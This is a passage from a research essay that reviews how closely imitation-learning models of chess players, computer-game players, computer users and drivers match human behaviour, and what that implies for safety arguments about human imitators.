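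Strength and human likeness are related to some extent, because people are also trying to win. The weakest Leela version tested, for example, matched at most 26% of human moves. But versions of Stockfish that searched to depths of 11, 13 and 15 matched people almost equally often, even though they differed considerably in strength. Limiting the search depth, the usual way to make an engine beatable, didn't make Stockfish play like a weaker person either, since every version matched 1900-rated players more often than 1100-rated ones. Yudkowsky's position predicts this pattern.

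### Maia's successors

Because the nine networks learned separately, the network for one rating level might predict that players would find a move, while the network for the next level up might predict that they would miss it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them in *Maia-2* with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. They wanted a balanced set of games, but games between players of very different strengths are rare, so they went through 5.1 billion games to select 169 million.

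*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which treats a game as a text whose words are moves. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

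*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token and learns how squares relate in different kinds of position. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) describes a much smaller network that was trained on a single low-end graphics chip and given the last 20 moves and the clock as input.

The table shows each model's result on its own test and on the test positions that Zhang and colleagues selected, where a direct comparison is possible.

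| Model | Human games | Parameters | Training hardware | Own test | Allie's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 12 million per band | 92 million in nine networks | – | up to 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 169 million | 23 million | 2 A100s, 13 days | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | 91 million | 355 million | 8 A6000s, 2 weeks | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Lichess blitz, 2023 to mid-2025 | 79 million | 8 A100s, 1 week | 57.1% | 57.1% |
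| Otter (2026) | 117 million | 15 million | 1 T4, over 30 days | 55.2% | – |

Training Allie took about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Maia-3 can't have taken more than about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the most that eight A100 chips can do in a week. Both are around a millionth of the compute used to train the largest language models. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7% on Allie's test, ahead of both Maia and Maia-2.

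Much of the progress came from giving models information that human players use. Tang and colleagues left out the game's earlier moves, expecting them to matter little. Monroe and colleagues found that including the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4% in a small version of Maia-3. In Tarun Kumar S's weaker network, the move history added 5.2 points to accuracy and the clock added another 2.4.

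### What the clock reveals

The Maia researchers discarded positions in which a player was short of time, so their models never learned how people play under time pressure. Allie's developers kept those positions in the training data but didn't give the model the time remaining. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) used a network with Maia-3's design and added the time control, both players' clocks and the pace of recent moves as inputs. Dziwniel and Lu trained it on 1.8 billion positions with one consumer graphics card, and their 79-million-parameter version beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points.

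To isolate the effect, the researchers also trained two smaller networks that differed only in whether they received the clock. The clock improved accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. In these low-time positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the network with the clock and 9.5% for the network without it. When the researchers gave the network with the clock the same positions but a false clock that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

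The network trained without clock information had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play. It was too weak when people had plenty of time and too strong when they had little, but the problem barely showed in its overall accuracy. Earlier researchers had treated hurried moves as noise and removed them from their tests as well. Someone recording an office worker could make the same mistake by leaving out days when work went badly.

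### How much of the error is human

Even a perfect model would often fail to predict a player's move, because people of the same rating choose different moves. *UniMaia* (2026) reports the average probability that several models gave to the move a person made. For Allie, this average was 36 to 44%, depending on the test set. If Allie's probabilities were exactly right, two players of the same rating would choose the same move about that often in the same position. Nobody can check this directly for most positions, because they occur only once.

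The noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach, therefore has to be extrapolated. Monroe and colleagues trained models with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters, which scored 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1%. The gain per doubling in size fell from about 0.54 points to 0.28. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, even an infinitely large model of this kind would score only about 57.7%. Knowing the time on the clock might add about another point, and knowing who is playing might add between half a point and five points, judging by attempts to model individual players. That puts the ceiling at roughly 60 to 64%. Of the 43 moves in 100 that Maia-3 misses, 36 to 40 would then be due to human unpredictability, 2 to 6 to information it lacks, and fewer than one to its size.

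These figures are rough, and such extrapolations have been wrong before. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size added only 0.3 points, which suggested a ceiling of about 56%. Maia-3 passed that ceiling with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters because its design suited the board better.

The gains are also flattening unevenly. Increasing Maia-2's data eightfold, from 21 million games to 169 million, raised its accuracy by half a point. Halving Allie's data lowered its accuracy by one point, probably because Allie is a larger model that had already gone through the same games 40 times and so benefited more from new ones. Monroe and colleagues report that accuracy seems to level off near 50% for weak and intermediate players, whose play is simple but erratic. Expert play is more consistent but harder to work out, and their model predicted it up to five points more accurately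 than earlier models without search.

Move matching measures only how often the model's top choice is the move the human played, so it misses errors in the other probabilities, which cross-entropy includes. Between the 3-million and 5-million-parameter versions of Maia-3, accuracy rose by 0.6 points and the loss fell by 0.032 nats per move, or about 0.05 nats for each point of accuracy. If that rate holds for the largest version, the 0.6 points it could gain from size correspond to about 0.03 nats per move, and adding the 1.34 points from the clock brings the total to about 0.10 nats. By the Direct Approach's formula, an ideal judge would need between 17 and 55 moves to recognize Maia-3. A typical online game has a little over 30 moves by each player, so Maia-3 would pass as human for between half a game and two games. Passing for 250 moves, as in Barnett and Besiroglu's grandmaster example,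 would require a divergence of about 0.007 nats per move.

### Copying players who are better than the copy

Zhang and colleagues put Allie on Lichess, where it and a Maia baseline played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Without search, Allie was evenly matched with most players. But against people rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated only 2136, even though it had trained on games at the 2500 level. Maia did about the same. Some opponents complained that Allie lost pieces for no reason they could see.

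Allie probably falls short of the strong players it imitates because they calculate, and a network that doesn't search can't always reproduce the results. It therefore plays some moves that look like an expert's but don't work. Allie also normally picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, which could explain some blunders, but a version that always played the most probable move while imitating a 2500-rated player still performed at only 2260. This fits Christiano's warning in *Against mimicry* that an imitator less able than its demonstrator may copy the person's failures more easily than the successes.

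Search fixed most of this. Allie's developers let it explore an average of 50 continuations per move, with more in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. It then performed at 2528 against the 2500-rated players, and its match with human moves rose slightly, to 55.9%. Yet McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search lowered Maia's match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) helps explain the difference. Its method penalizes search for departing from the probabilities learned from people, and most settings improved both strength and prediction of human moves. Some versions beat the network without search in more than 90% of games while also predicting human moves better. A model therefore seems to need some of an expert's ability before it can resemble the expert.

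Opponents also complained about Allie's blunders late in the game, although its accuracy on recorded games was highest near the end. Distribution shift may be part of the reason, since the accuracy test uses only positions that people reached. The players also knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their opinions.

### Copying one player

Maia, Allie and their successors imitate a typical player of a given rating. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) instead trained Maia further on the games of one person at a time. These personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 points better than the best standard Maia. According to *Matilda* (2026), this method needs at least 5,000 games per player, and the standard Maia is often better when there are only about 1,000. At three minutes a game, 5,000 games take 250 hours to play.

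Later methods need much less data from each player because they start from what a model has learned from other players. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), first trains on a set of prototype players with long records. Its initial description of a newcomer comes from similar prototypes or from the newcomer's rating, and it adjusts that description using as few as 20 games, or about an hour of play. One of the two methods in *Amadeus* (2026) leaves the general model unchanged and learns only 128 numbers for each player. At ordinary precision, these take up about 4,000 bits, far fewer than the million bits allotted in the earlier calculations to describing one person's conduct. But they can express only the differences between players that the general model can already use.

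Training on individual players sometimes improves accuracy only slightly. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), it raised Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5%, starting from the model's top band, which groups together all players rated above 2000. The researchers who built the first personal models also called accurate models of grandmasters an elusive goal.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that identifies chess players from their moves alone. Given 100 games by a player, it could pick that player out from thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy. A system like this could test whether a model faithfully imitates a particular player. To pass, the model would have to play more like that player than any of the other candidates does, including those with the same rating. A model of the typical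 1900-rated player would almost certainly fail.

A player makes about 3,000 moves in one hundred games. A copy could pass an ideal judge over that many moves only if its divergence from the player were below 0.0006 nats per move, 50 to 170 times smaller than the estimate for Maia-3. The gap for an individual player is larger still, because the Maia-3 estimate is for players of a given rating in general, and each player differs from the average.

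Identifying a player is much easier than imitating one. Given 100 games, the personal models from 2020 could pick the right player out of 400 with 98.3% accuracy, although they still mispredicted a large share of that player's moves. With only ten games, and only the later moves of each, accuracy fell to 11%. A player's favorite openings probably help a good deal with identification.

This is mixed evidence on Wei Dai's view that general data can't replace records of the person being imitated. Training on other people's games cut the number of a player's own games needed for a useful personal model from 5,000 to 20. But players are easy to identify from their games, which shows how much a model of everyone else misses about each player.

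### The price of winning

Leela needs no human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games against itself are enough to take it from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. Each Maia network trained on the same number of human games and matched human moves 51 to 53% of the time.

Self-play uses computation in place of human time. Monroe and colleagues say that generating the games takes by far the most computation in training, since the engine evaluates hundreds of positions before each move. A Leela run from 2024 evaluated 600 positions per move with a network of 100 million parameters. Playing 12 million games of 100 half-moves each this way would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming about 4 billion operations per evaluation. That is at least twice Maia-3's training compute and about five times Allie's. Leela's earlier, smaller networks would have needed less.

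A superhuman engine and the best human-like models therefore need similar amounts of compute, within about a factor of ten. That compute makes the engine far stronger than any person, but it lets the imitator pass as human to an ideal judge for perhaps two games. The imitator also needs records of human games. If each player spent three minutes on a game, Allie's 91 million games took people 9 million hours, or about 4,500 working years. Lichess players supplied those hours for free, but few people would do the same for other tasks.

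Chess thus supports Yudkowsky and Wei Dai on close imitation, as Cohen conceded it would. It also supports Christiano's view that rough imitation is an efficient way to gain ability, since Allie reached grandmaster strength from human games and a little search. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to copy an engine and reached a grandmaster-level rating online without any search. It trained on 15 billion data points, not many more than the 9 billion human positions used for Maia-2. The same design can serve both purposes. Monroe and colleagues put theirs into Leela, which then beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

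Strength and human likeness are also separate in Go. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that AlphaGo's first network, trained on games from an online server, predicted 55.7% of human moves. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019), has a top choice that matches a strong amateur's move in only 39.5% of the midgame positions in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026). A separate version of KataGo imitates people of a chosen rank or historical era. It could be set to imitate players of Shusaku's time, but that is much less specific than imitating Shusaku himself.

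Board games make it unusually easy to train both strong engines and imitators of human play. An engine can practice without limit because the rules define winning, and an imitator has hundreds of millions of records in which the board shows nearly everything relevant to the next move. Few jobs offer either advantage. Chess mistakes are also harmless and frequent (people in time trouble blunder on more than one move in ten), and every game starts from the same position. Match rates measured under these conditions can't show how often an imitator would do something that its demonstrator does once in a million actions, or never.

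## Models trained on keyboard and mouse recordings

In Cohen's proposal, the household acts only through a computer. The closest existing experiments train models on recordings of people using computers, which pair screen images with the key presses and mouse movements that followed. These recordings cover a much wider range of behavior than chess records do, but no rating system exists for that behavior. Researchers judge a model's skill by what it gets done, such as the items it collects in a game, and rarely measure how closely its behavior resembles a person's.

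The data is also harder to collect. Chess websites store every move, whereas a video of someone using a computer doesn't show which keys the person pressed.

### From video to actions

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way around this problem at OpenAI. They worked with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Their method has four steps:

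1. Contractors play as usual while software records the screen and every key press and mouse movement.
2. Researchers use these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at a stretch of video and infers which action the player took at each moment.
3. The inverse dynamics model labels a much larger collection of internet videos with the actions that the players probably took.
4. A second model learns from the labeled videos by behavioral cloning. It sees only the frames up to a given moment and predicts the next action.

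Inferring an action is much easier than predicting it, because an inverse dynamics model is also given what happened afterwards. If a K appears in a document, the writer almost certainly pressed K. Predicting that keypress requires working out what the writer means to say. In Minecraft, inverse dynamics models needed about a hundredth as much data as clones trained on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues trained their best model on 1,962 hours, but 100 hours gave labels that were about as useful for cloning.

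On recordings held back from training, the best inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. When a video is ambiguous, the model presumably predicts what players usually do, so its errors would make people look more typical than they are. Such errors matter little for learning to chop wood, but they could erase the rare behavior that a safe imitator has to reproduce.

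### Copying Minecraft players

Baker and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They found about 270,000 hours of video and kept about 70,000, leaving out other versions of the game and footage with logos or the player's face on the screen. They trained a clone with half a billion parameters on 30 passes through this footage. Training took nine days on 720 V100 graphics chips, which can do at most about 7 × 10²² FLOP in that time.

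The clone learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals, and climb by jumping and placing a block under its feet. Players do all of these things, but the clone did some of them far less often. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that players need for most tools, in an hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44.

Baker and colleagues then trained the clone further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, after which it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before. If that multiple applies to the hourly rate, the model made about 40 tables an hour, seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. The new recordings covered only the first minutes of a game, when players make a table, so the model may have kept repeating what players do then. If so, the further training taught it a skill but also made it use that skill more often than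 the people it was copying.

Making a diamond pickaxe takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, and the model learned to do it only through reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues rewarded it for each item along the way and penalized it for its KL divergence from the clone. After 1.3 million games of ten minutes each, it succeeded more often than people at the earlier stages but less often at the last:

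| Item | Model | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A model that started from random play earned almost no reward, because cutting one log from a tree with human controls takes 60 attack actions in a row, which random play almost never produces. Starting from the clone, reinforcement learning needed about 14 billion frames, less than a tenth of the 150 billion that the clone had processed. Rough imitation was again an efficient way to start learning a skill, as Christiano expected. The model then passed human level on some items without imitating any person more closely, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

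The loss is a rough measure of fidelity. The clone kept getting better at predicting the web videos during training, but after the seventh pass it began to get worse at predicting the contractors, even though it played no worse. Baker and colleagues thought that the contractors might play differently from people who post videos, or that the contractors' footage might look different. If the first explanation is right, the clone was becoming more like the people who post videos and less like the contractors, and this didn't show in how well it played.

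### Forty games and a scaling law

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) used mainly real recordings instead of inferred labels. Experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of over 40 games, mostly shooting, racing and other action games. At 20 frames a second, that is about 600 million pairs of images and actions. Its model, Pixels2Play, comes in four sizes from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and plays in real time on a consumer graphics card. One pass through the data with the largest version takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting the part of the model that processes images.

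Larger versions played somewhat better. In a hovercraft race built for testing, the largest took 36.8 seconds per lap on average and the smallest took 41.1. Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players, but their raters compared the four versions with one another, not with people. Without knowing which version they were watching, the raters counted faults such as hitting walls, missing targets and moving in ways that no human would, for example by repeating a loop. Adding up the published counts for the games *Doom* and *Quake* gives these rates:

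| Parameters | Play rated | Non-human movements per 100 seconds | Other faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 945 seconds | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 300 million | 1,174 seconds | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 600 million | 882 seconds | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.2 billion | 908 seconds | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Skill and human likeness both improved with model size, though the counts are small. The largest model still did something recognizably non-human about once every 100 seconds. Raters might also have marked a few movements by real players as non-human, and there is no human baseline to correct for such errors.

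Yue and colleagues also measured how the largest model's error fell as they increased the data from 6% to 100% of a 7,000-hour subset. The fitted curve is

L = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of frames. L is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy. By this formula, halving the reducible part takes about 19 times as much data. For language models, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes 7 to 12 times as much.

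With 500 million frames, the formula gives a perplexity of 1.129. The logarithms of 1.129 and 1.111 differ by 0.016 nats, which is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the players and the model. An ideal judge would therefore need about 110 predictions to recognize the model. This is 5.5 seconds of play if each frame counts as one prediction, or 1.4 seconds if each of the four key slots in a frame counts separately. The judge would probably need less time, because the estimate leaves out the mouse and counts everything that more data can't remove as human unpredictability.

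On the more favorable reading, a model would need about 200 million hours of recordings to pass for a full minute, and more than a century of nonstop play from everyone alive to pass for an hour. A curve fitted to five dataset sizes can't be reliably extended that far, but it suggests that the present method won't closely copy a player with any realistic amount of data.

Tests on recorded data also overstated how well the model would play live. The training videos were compressed and the live screen was not, and the programs that shrank the images for training and for live play produced output that differed in ways too small to see. These differences were enough to make a model with good test results play badly. The researchers reduced the gap by using the same resizing program for both and by randomly altering the training images. They also had people take over when the model got stuck and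 added these corrections to the training data, as in DAgger.

### Right action, wrong reason

A recording shows which actions followed which images, but not why. Drivers who brake for an obstacle keep braking for a while, so a lit brake light predicts braking very well. A model that relies on the light will be right in nearly every frame but will fail to brake when an obstacle first appears. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

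The risk is greater when a model receives its own past actions as input, because it can simply continue what it was doing. Yue and colleagues gave Pixels2Play its past actions anyway because this made its play look more human. People hold a direction for several seconds or pause to look around, whereas a version given only the screen tended to act continuously.

The researchers first studied a small version of the braking problem. A network received one input for the obstacle, one for the brake light and three of random noise. The simplest kind of network, which adds up weighted inputs, could represent the right rule but made no progress toward learning it. Networks with more layers learned it, and deeper ones learned it faster.

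For the full-size models, Yue and colleagues replaced about half the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed. If a model only continued its past actions, its predictions would not change. The predictions changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, except when the dataset was very small. Scale therefore seems to reduce this form of causal confusion without any special remedy.

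However, the test measures how much a model depends on the screen, not whether it depends on the right part of the screen. Suppose a clerk checks the bank details on every invoice before approving it, and nearly all the invoices in the record are genuine. A model might learn to approve any invoice that looks complete. It would score well on the test, because its predictions would change a lot if someone swapped in random screens, but it would still approve forgeries that look complete. More data of the same kind would help only if it included enough forgeries.

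### Eleven million hours of screen recordings

Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, extended the method from games to general computer use. In February 2026 it introduced FDM-1, which is described in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used that model to label 11 million hours of video. The company says that such video, including film editing, livestreamed programming and gaming, has accumulated online over two decades.

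Eleven million hours is 1,375,000 eight-hour days (5,500 working years), about a tenth of the 14 million days in Yudkowsky's estimate. FDM-1 has trained on only part of the corpus. The announcement doesn't give the size of that part, the number of parameters or the training compute.

Screen recordings pose problems that Minecraft doesn't. Copying text usually changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it, perhaps minutes later. The inverse dynamics model therefore processes a whole stretch of video at once, fills in the actions it is most confident about, and uses those to infer the rest. Many actions also depend on what the person saw or decided much earlier. According to Standard Intelligence, OpenAI's Minecraft model could use only the last six seconds of play, while FDM-1 can fit about an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens.

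In the company's tests, models trained on inferred labels did better than models trained on the contractors' real key presses at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating menus. They improved more slowly at typing and verbal memory, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. The slower improvement at typing is a problem for Cohen's purpose, because his household acts mainly by typing.

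All of these tests measure skill, but a skilled model can behave very differently from a person. In another demonstration, FDM-1 found a bug in a mock banking app by trying to reach as many different states of the app as possible, which few bank customers would do.

Standard Intelligence contrasts its approach with the usual way to build a computer-using agent, in which developers start with a model already trained on images and text, train it further on screenshots annotated by contractors, and then use reinforcement learning for each kind of task. That method needs few recordings of people at work, and developers who use it aren't trying to make the agent behave like a person.

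### When a closer copy plays no better

The evidence is mixed on whether lower prediction error always brings better play, and much of it comes from non-human demonstrators. If lower error always did improve play, developers who wanted skill would get fidelity as a by-product.

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained models to imitate programs that play eight Atari games and NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. As they increased compute, the models' loss fell smoothly and their scores rose. A model matched the program it imitated in all but one of the Atari games. In NetHack, the best model scored 7,784 after training on tens of billions of actions, while the program it imitated averaged about 17,000. Human players average around 127,000, so even a perfect copy of that program would score far below them.

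Part of the NetHack gap may come from information the clone lacked. The program it imitated keeps track of events from much earlier in the game and checks its inventory. The clone's loss fell when the researchers let it see up to 4,096 steps of history, and fell again when they gave it the inventory. A recording of a person leaves out more, because no file contains everything the person remembers.

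*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) used 8.6 years, or about 75,000 hours, of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game for two teams of four. Loss again followed power laws, but the data requirement depended heavily on the model's design. With ten times as much compute, it was best to train on 4.8 times as much data if the model received each image as 540 tokens, but only 2.2 times as much if it received each image as a single summary. Estimates of the hours needed for imitation therefore apply only to the design that produced them.

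Pearce and colleagues measured the models' loss but not their gameplay. They argued that loss is a good stand-in for skill when each example is used only once, and showed that the two were very strongly correlated in Tuyls and colleagues' games. But the clones in those games copied programs, and could match most of them almost exactly.

The link did not hold in Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) first trained a clone on 27 minutes of human play. It followed the ball, but its peg often ended up against the walls, where people rarely put it. To study the effect of more data, they switched to recordings of a program, which they could generate without limit, and increased the data about 60-fold, from 27 minutes to 28 hours.

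The clones became better at predicting the program's actions, explaining 67% of the variation, up from 44%. Yet at every size, they did worse than the program by about 0.015 goals per round. Sohm and colleagues attribute this gap to distribution shift. Their network also had only about 5,000 parameters, so a larger one might have continued to improve. But the result shows that an imitator can become more accurate on recorded situations without performing any better in the situations its own actions create.

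Yue and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model to label about ten times as much video as they had real recordings of human play. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on the labeled video, then on the real recordings. Its loss was substantially lower than that of a model trained only on the real recordings, but it did about as well on the automated tests, and raters had no significant preference for its play. The researchers suspect it had picked up movements from other games that looked odd in the ones it was playing.

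In chess, models could become more skilled without becoming more humanlike. These experiments show that models can also become more accurate on recordings without becoming more skilled or more humanlike in live play. Test loss would therefore not be enough for an imitator's safety case, which would have to rest on how the imitator behaves when acting on its own.

### What the recordings leave out

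Cohen's household labels would require knowing who acted, but large collections of recordings seldom preserve this information. Pearce and colleagues removed players' account numbers to protect their privacy, so a model trained on their data can't learn to imitate a particular player. Web video is also biased because people choose what to post, often edit it, and know that others will watch. A model trained on it therefore learns partly to imitate people performing.

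The recordings also lack the reasons for actions. Pearce and colleagues point out that a player who keeps running straight ahead may be chasing an enemy, fleeing from one or heading for a checkpoint. The player presses the same keys in each case but will act differently afterward. Yue and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasons by having a commercial AI model watch the videos and write down instructions the player might have been following, such as "move toward the skull gate". They acknowledge that several instructions can fit the same behavior. For a safety case, the reason can matter more than the action, as when one employee declines a bribe out of honesty and another types the same refusal because the sum is too small.

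The most serious gap is in imitating rare but important actions. In a maze in *Quake*, a player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The people in the recordings often pressed a button while turning around, so these presses took up very few frames and hardly affected the loss. The largest version of Pixels2Play pressed all three in only about 20% of attempts. Adding the instruction "press the red button" raised this to about 80%. A model can imitate walking, turning and shooting well and still leave out the action that decides the outcome. The instruction fixed most of the failures, but writing it requires knowing in advance which action matters.

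Ordinary data cleaning widens the gap. Yue and colleagues ran an early model over their recordings and flagged videos for human review if the model assigned them too low a probability. Pearce and colleagues removed data from players they describe as bad actors. Both steps make sense for teaching a model to play, but they can remove the unusual behavior that a safety researcher would want to examine. An imitator trained on the remaining data may be unprepared for the situations that provoked that behavior.

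The largest corpus, at 11 million hours, is big enough to put a bound on how often people do rare harmful things. If a search of it found no instance of some harmful act, the rate of that act would be below once in 3.7 million hours with 95% confidence, or once in about 1,800 working years. This would be useful evidence about how safe people are, which any imitator would have to match. However, people editing films and playing games have few chances to do serious harm, so finding none would be weak evidence of how they would behave with access to a company's bank account.

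### What recording people costs

Baker and colleagues put the cost of the contractor data their method actually needed at about $2,000. If this refers to the 100 hours that proved sufficient, the rate was about $20 an hour. The table applies that rate to each set of recordings, though the people who supplied the web videos and the *Bleeding Edge* data were not paid to record themselves.

| Recordings | Hours | Eight-hour days | Cost at $20 an hour |
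|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Minecraft contractors | 1,962 | 245 | $39,000 |
| Pixels2Play | 8,300 | 1,040 | $166,000 |
| FDM-1 contractors | 40,000 | 5,000 | $800,000 |
| OpenAI's Minecraft web videos | 70,000 | 8,750 | $1.4 million |
| *Bleeding Edge* | 75,000 | 9,400 | $1.5 million |
| FDM-1 corpus | 11 million | 1,375,000 | $220 million |
| Yudkowsky's estimate for a million predictors | 112 million | 14 million | $2.2 billion |

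A large company could afford even the last figure, but $20 an hour is enough to hire people who can play Minecraft. Skilled professionals cost several times more, and Yudkowsky also wanted his demonstrators vetted.

An employer can record its own staff without paying for extra hours. With 10,000 employees, it would match the length of the FDM-1 corpus in 138 working days and reach 14 million days of recordings in less than six years. These recordings could also fill some of the gaps in game and web data, because the employer would know who each person was and the work would have real consequences.

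Meta's suspended program recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements but took only periodic snapshots of their screens, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* (2026). A model trained to imitate an employee would therefore often have had the actions without the image that prompted them. Occasional images may be enough to teach a model how to use menus, but not why someone chose a particular item.

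At first, Meta employees couldn't opt out of the recording. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements, according to Business Standard. People who know their recordings could leak, as Meta's did, may behave differently at their computers, and a model trained on those recordings would then learn how they act when they feel watched.

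Meta has indicated that participation will be optional if the program returns, but volunteers might differ from their colleagues. Employees with something to hide would be among the least likely to sign up. Their absence would help if the aim were to copy only honest people, but it would make the recordings unreliable for estimating how often employees in general do harm.

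## Driving, where human safety can be counted

Governments count how often drivers do serious harm, but nobody knows how often office workers do serious harm at their computers. Police record most serious crashes, and highway agencies estimate how far everyone drove. Together these figures give a human crash rate that an imitator would have to match. Researchers can also measure how closely a simulated driver resembles a real one, so they can compare safety with human likeness in driving, much as they can compare playing strength with human likeness in chess.

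### How rarely people crash

Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, lists NHTSA's estimates of how many vehicles were in crashes of each severity. The rates below are calculated from those estimates and the total mileage. They count a two-car crash twice, which is correct for judging a single driver. The last column assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

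| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Vehicles involved | Per million miles | Miles per crash | Hours per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,945,000 | 3.3 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Injury, not fatal | 3,074,500 | 0.93 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| Fatal | 55,620 | 0.017 | 59 million | 2 million |

Someone who drove 2,000 hours a year would be in an injury crash about once every 18 years and in a fatal crash about once every thousand years. The roads have become somewhat safer since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts deaths per 100 million miles at 1.19 in 2024, 1.10 in 2025 and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026.

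An imitator needs recordings of people avoiding crashes, but not of the crashes themselves. Suppose that drivers narrowly avoid a hundred crashes for every one that police record, and that each near miss lasts five seconds. A recording would then contain one near miss per 100 hours, and near misses would make up 1/72,000 of its length. An imitator could handle all of them badly with almost no effect on its average loss.

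### Where cloned drivers failed

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and boxes for other road users, so it didn't have to learn to interpret raw sensor data. It predicted the car's path over the next two seconds.

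In simulation, a pure clone stopped at stop signs and red lights and stayed in its lane. But when the researchers parked a car on its side of the street, the clone hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. When they started the clone off-center approaching a curve, it didn't recover in any of 20 tests. Experts rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of recovery. The kart that Ross and colleagues trained had the same problem.

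The researchers had already taken one precaution. In half the training examples, they hid the car's past motion to prevent causal confusion, such as stopping at a sign only if the car is already slowing down. To fix the remaining failures, they made three more changes:

- They altered recorded paths by shifting the car up to half a meter and turning it up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the expert had gone.
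- They penalized the network for predicting paths that overlapped other road users or left the road.
- In a random half of the examples, they turned off the imitation loss, so that only these penalties and a few related training signals counted.

The final version recovered in all 20 tests and hit the parked car in only 10% of them, including some in which it may have been going too fast for any driver to avoid a collision. It then drove a real car. But on ordinary recordings, it predicted the expert's path less accurately than the pure clone did.

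The better driver therefore scored worse on the usual test of imitation, but that test covers only situations that experts reached. A person who found the car half a meter off-center would steer back, so the final version was probably more like a person in situations that its own errors created.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planning systems was to crash or nearly crash in them. The study compared four ways of training a driver. The first was plain cloning. The second, MGAIL, also imitated people but practiced in a simulator, where it learned to correct its own errors. The third was reinforcement learning, with a reward that only penalized getting within about a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the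 road. The fourth combined this reward with cloning.

The table shows the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
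| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

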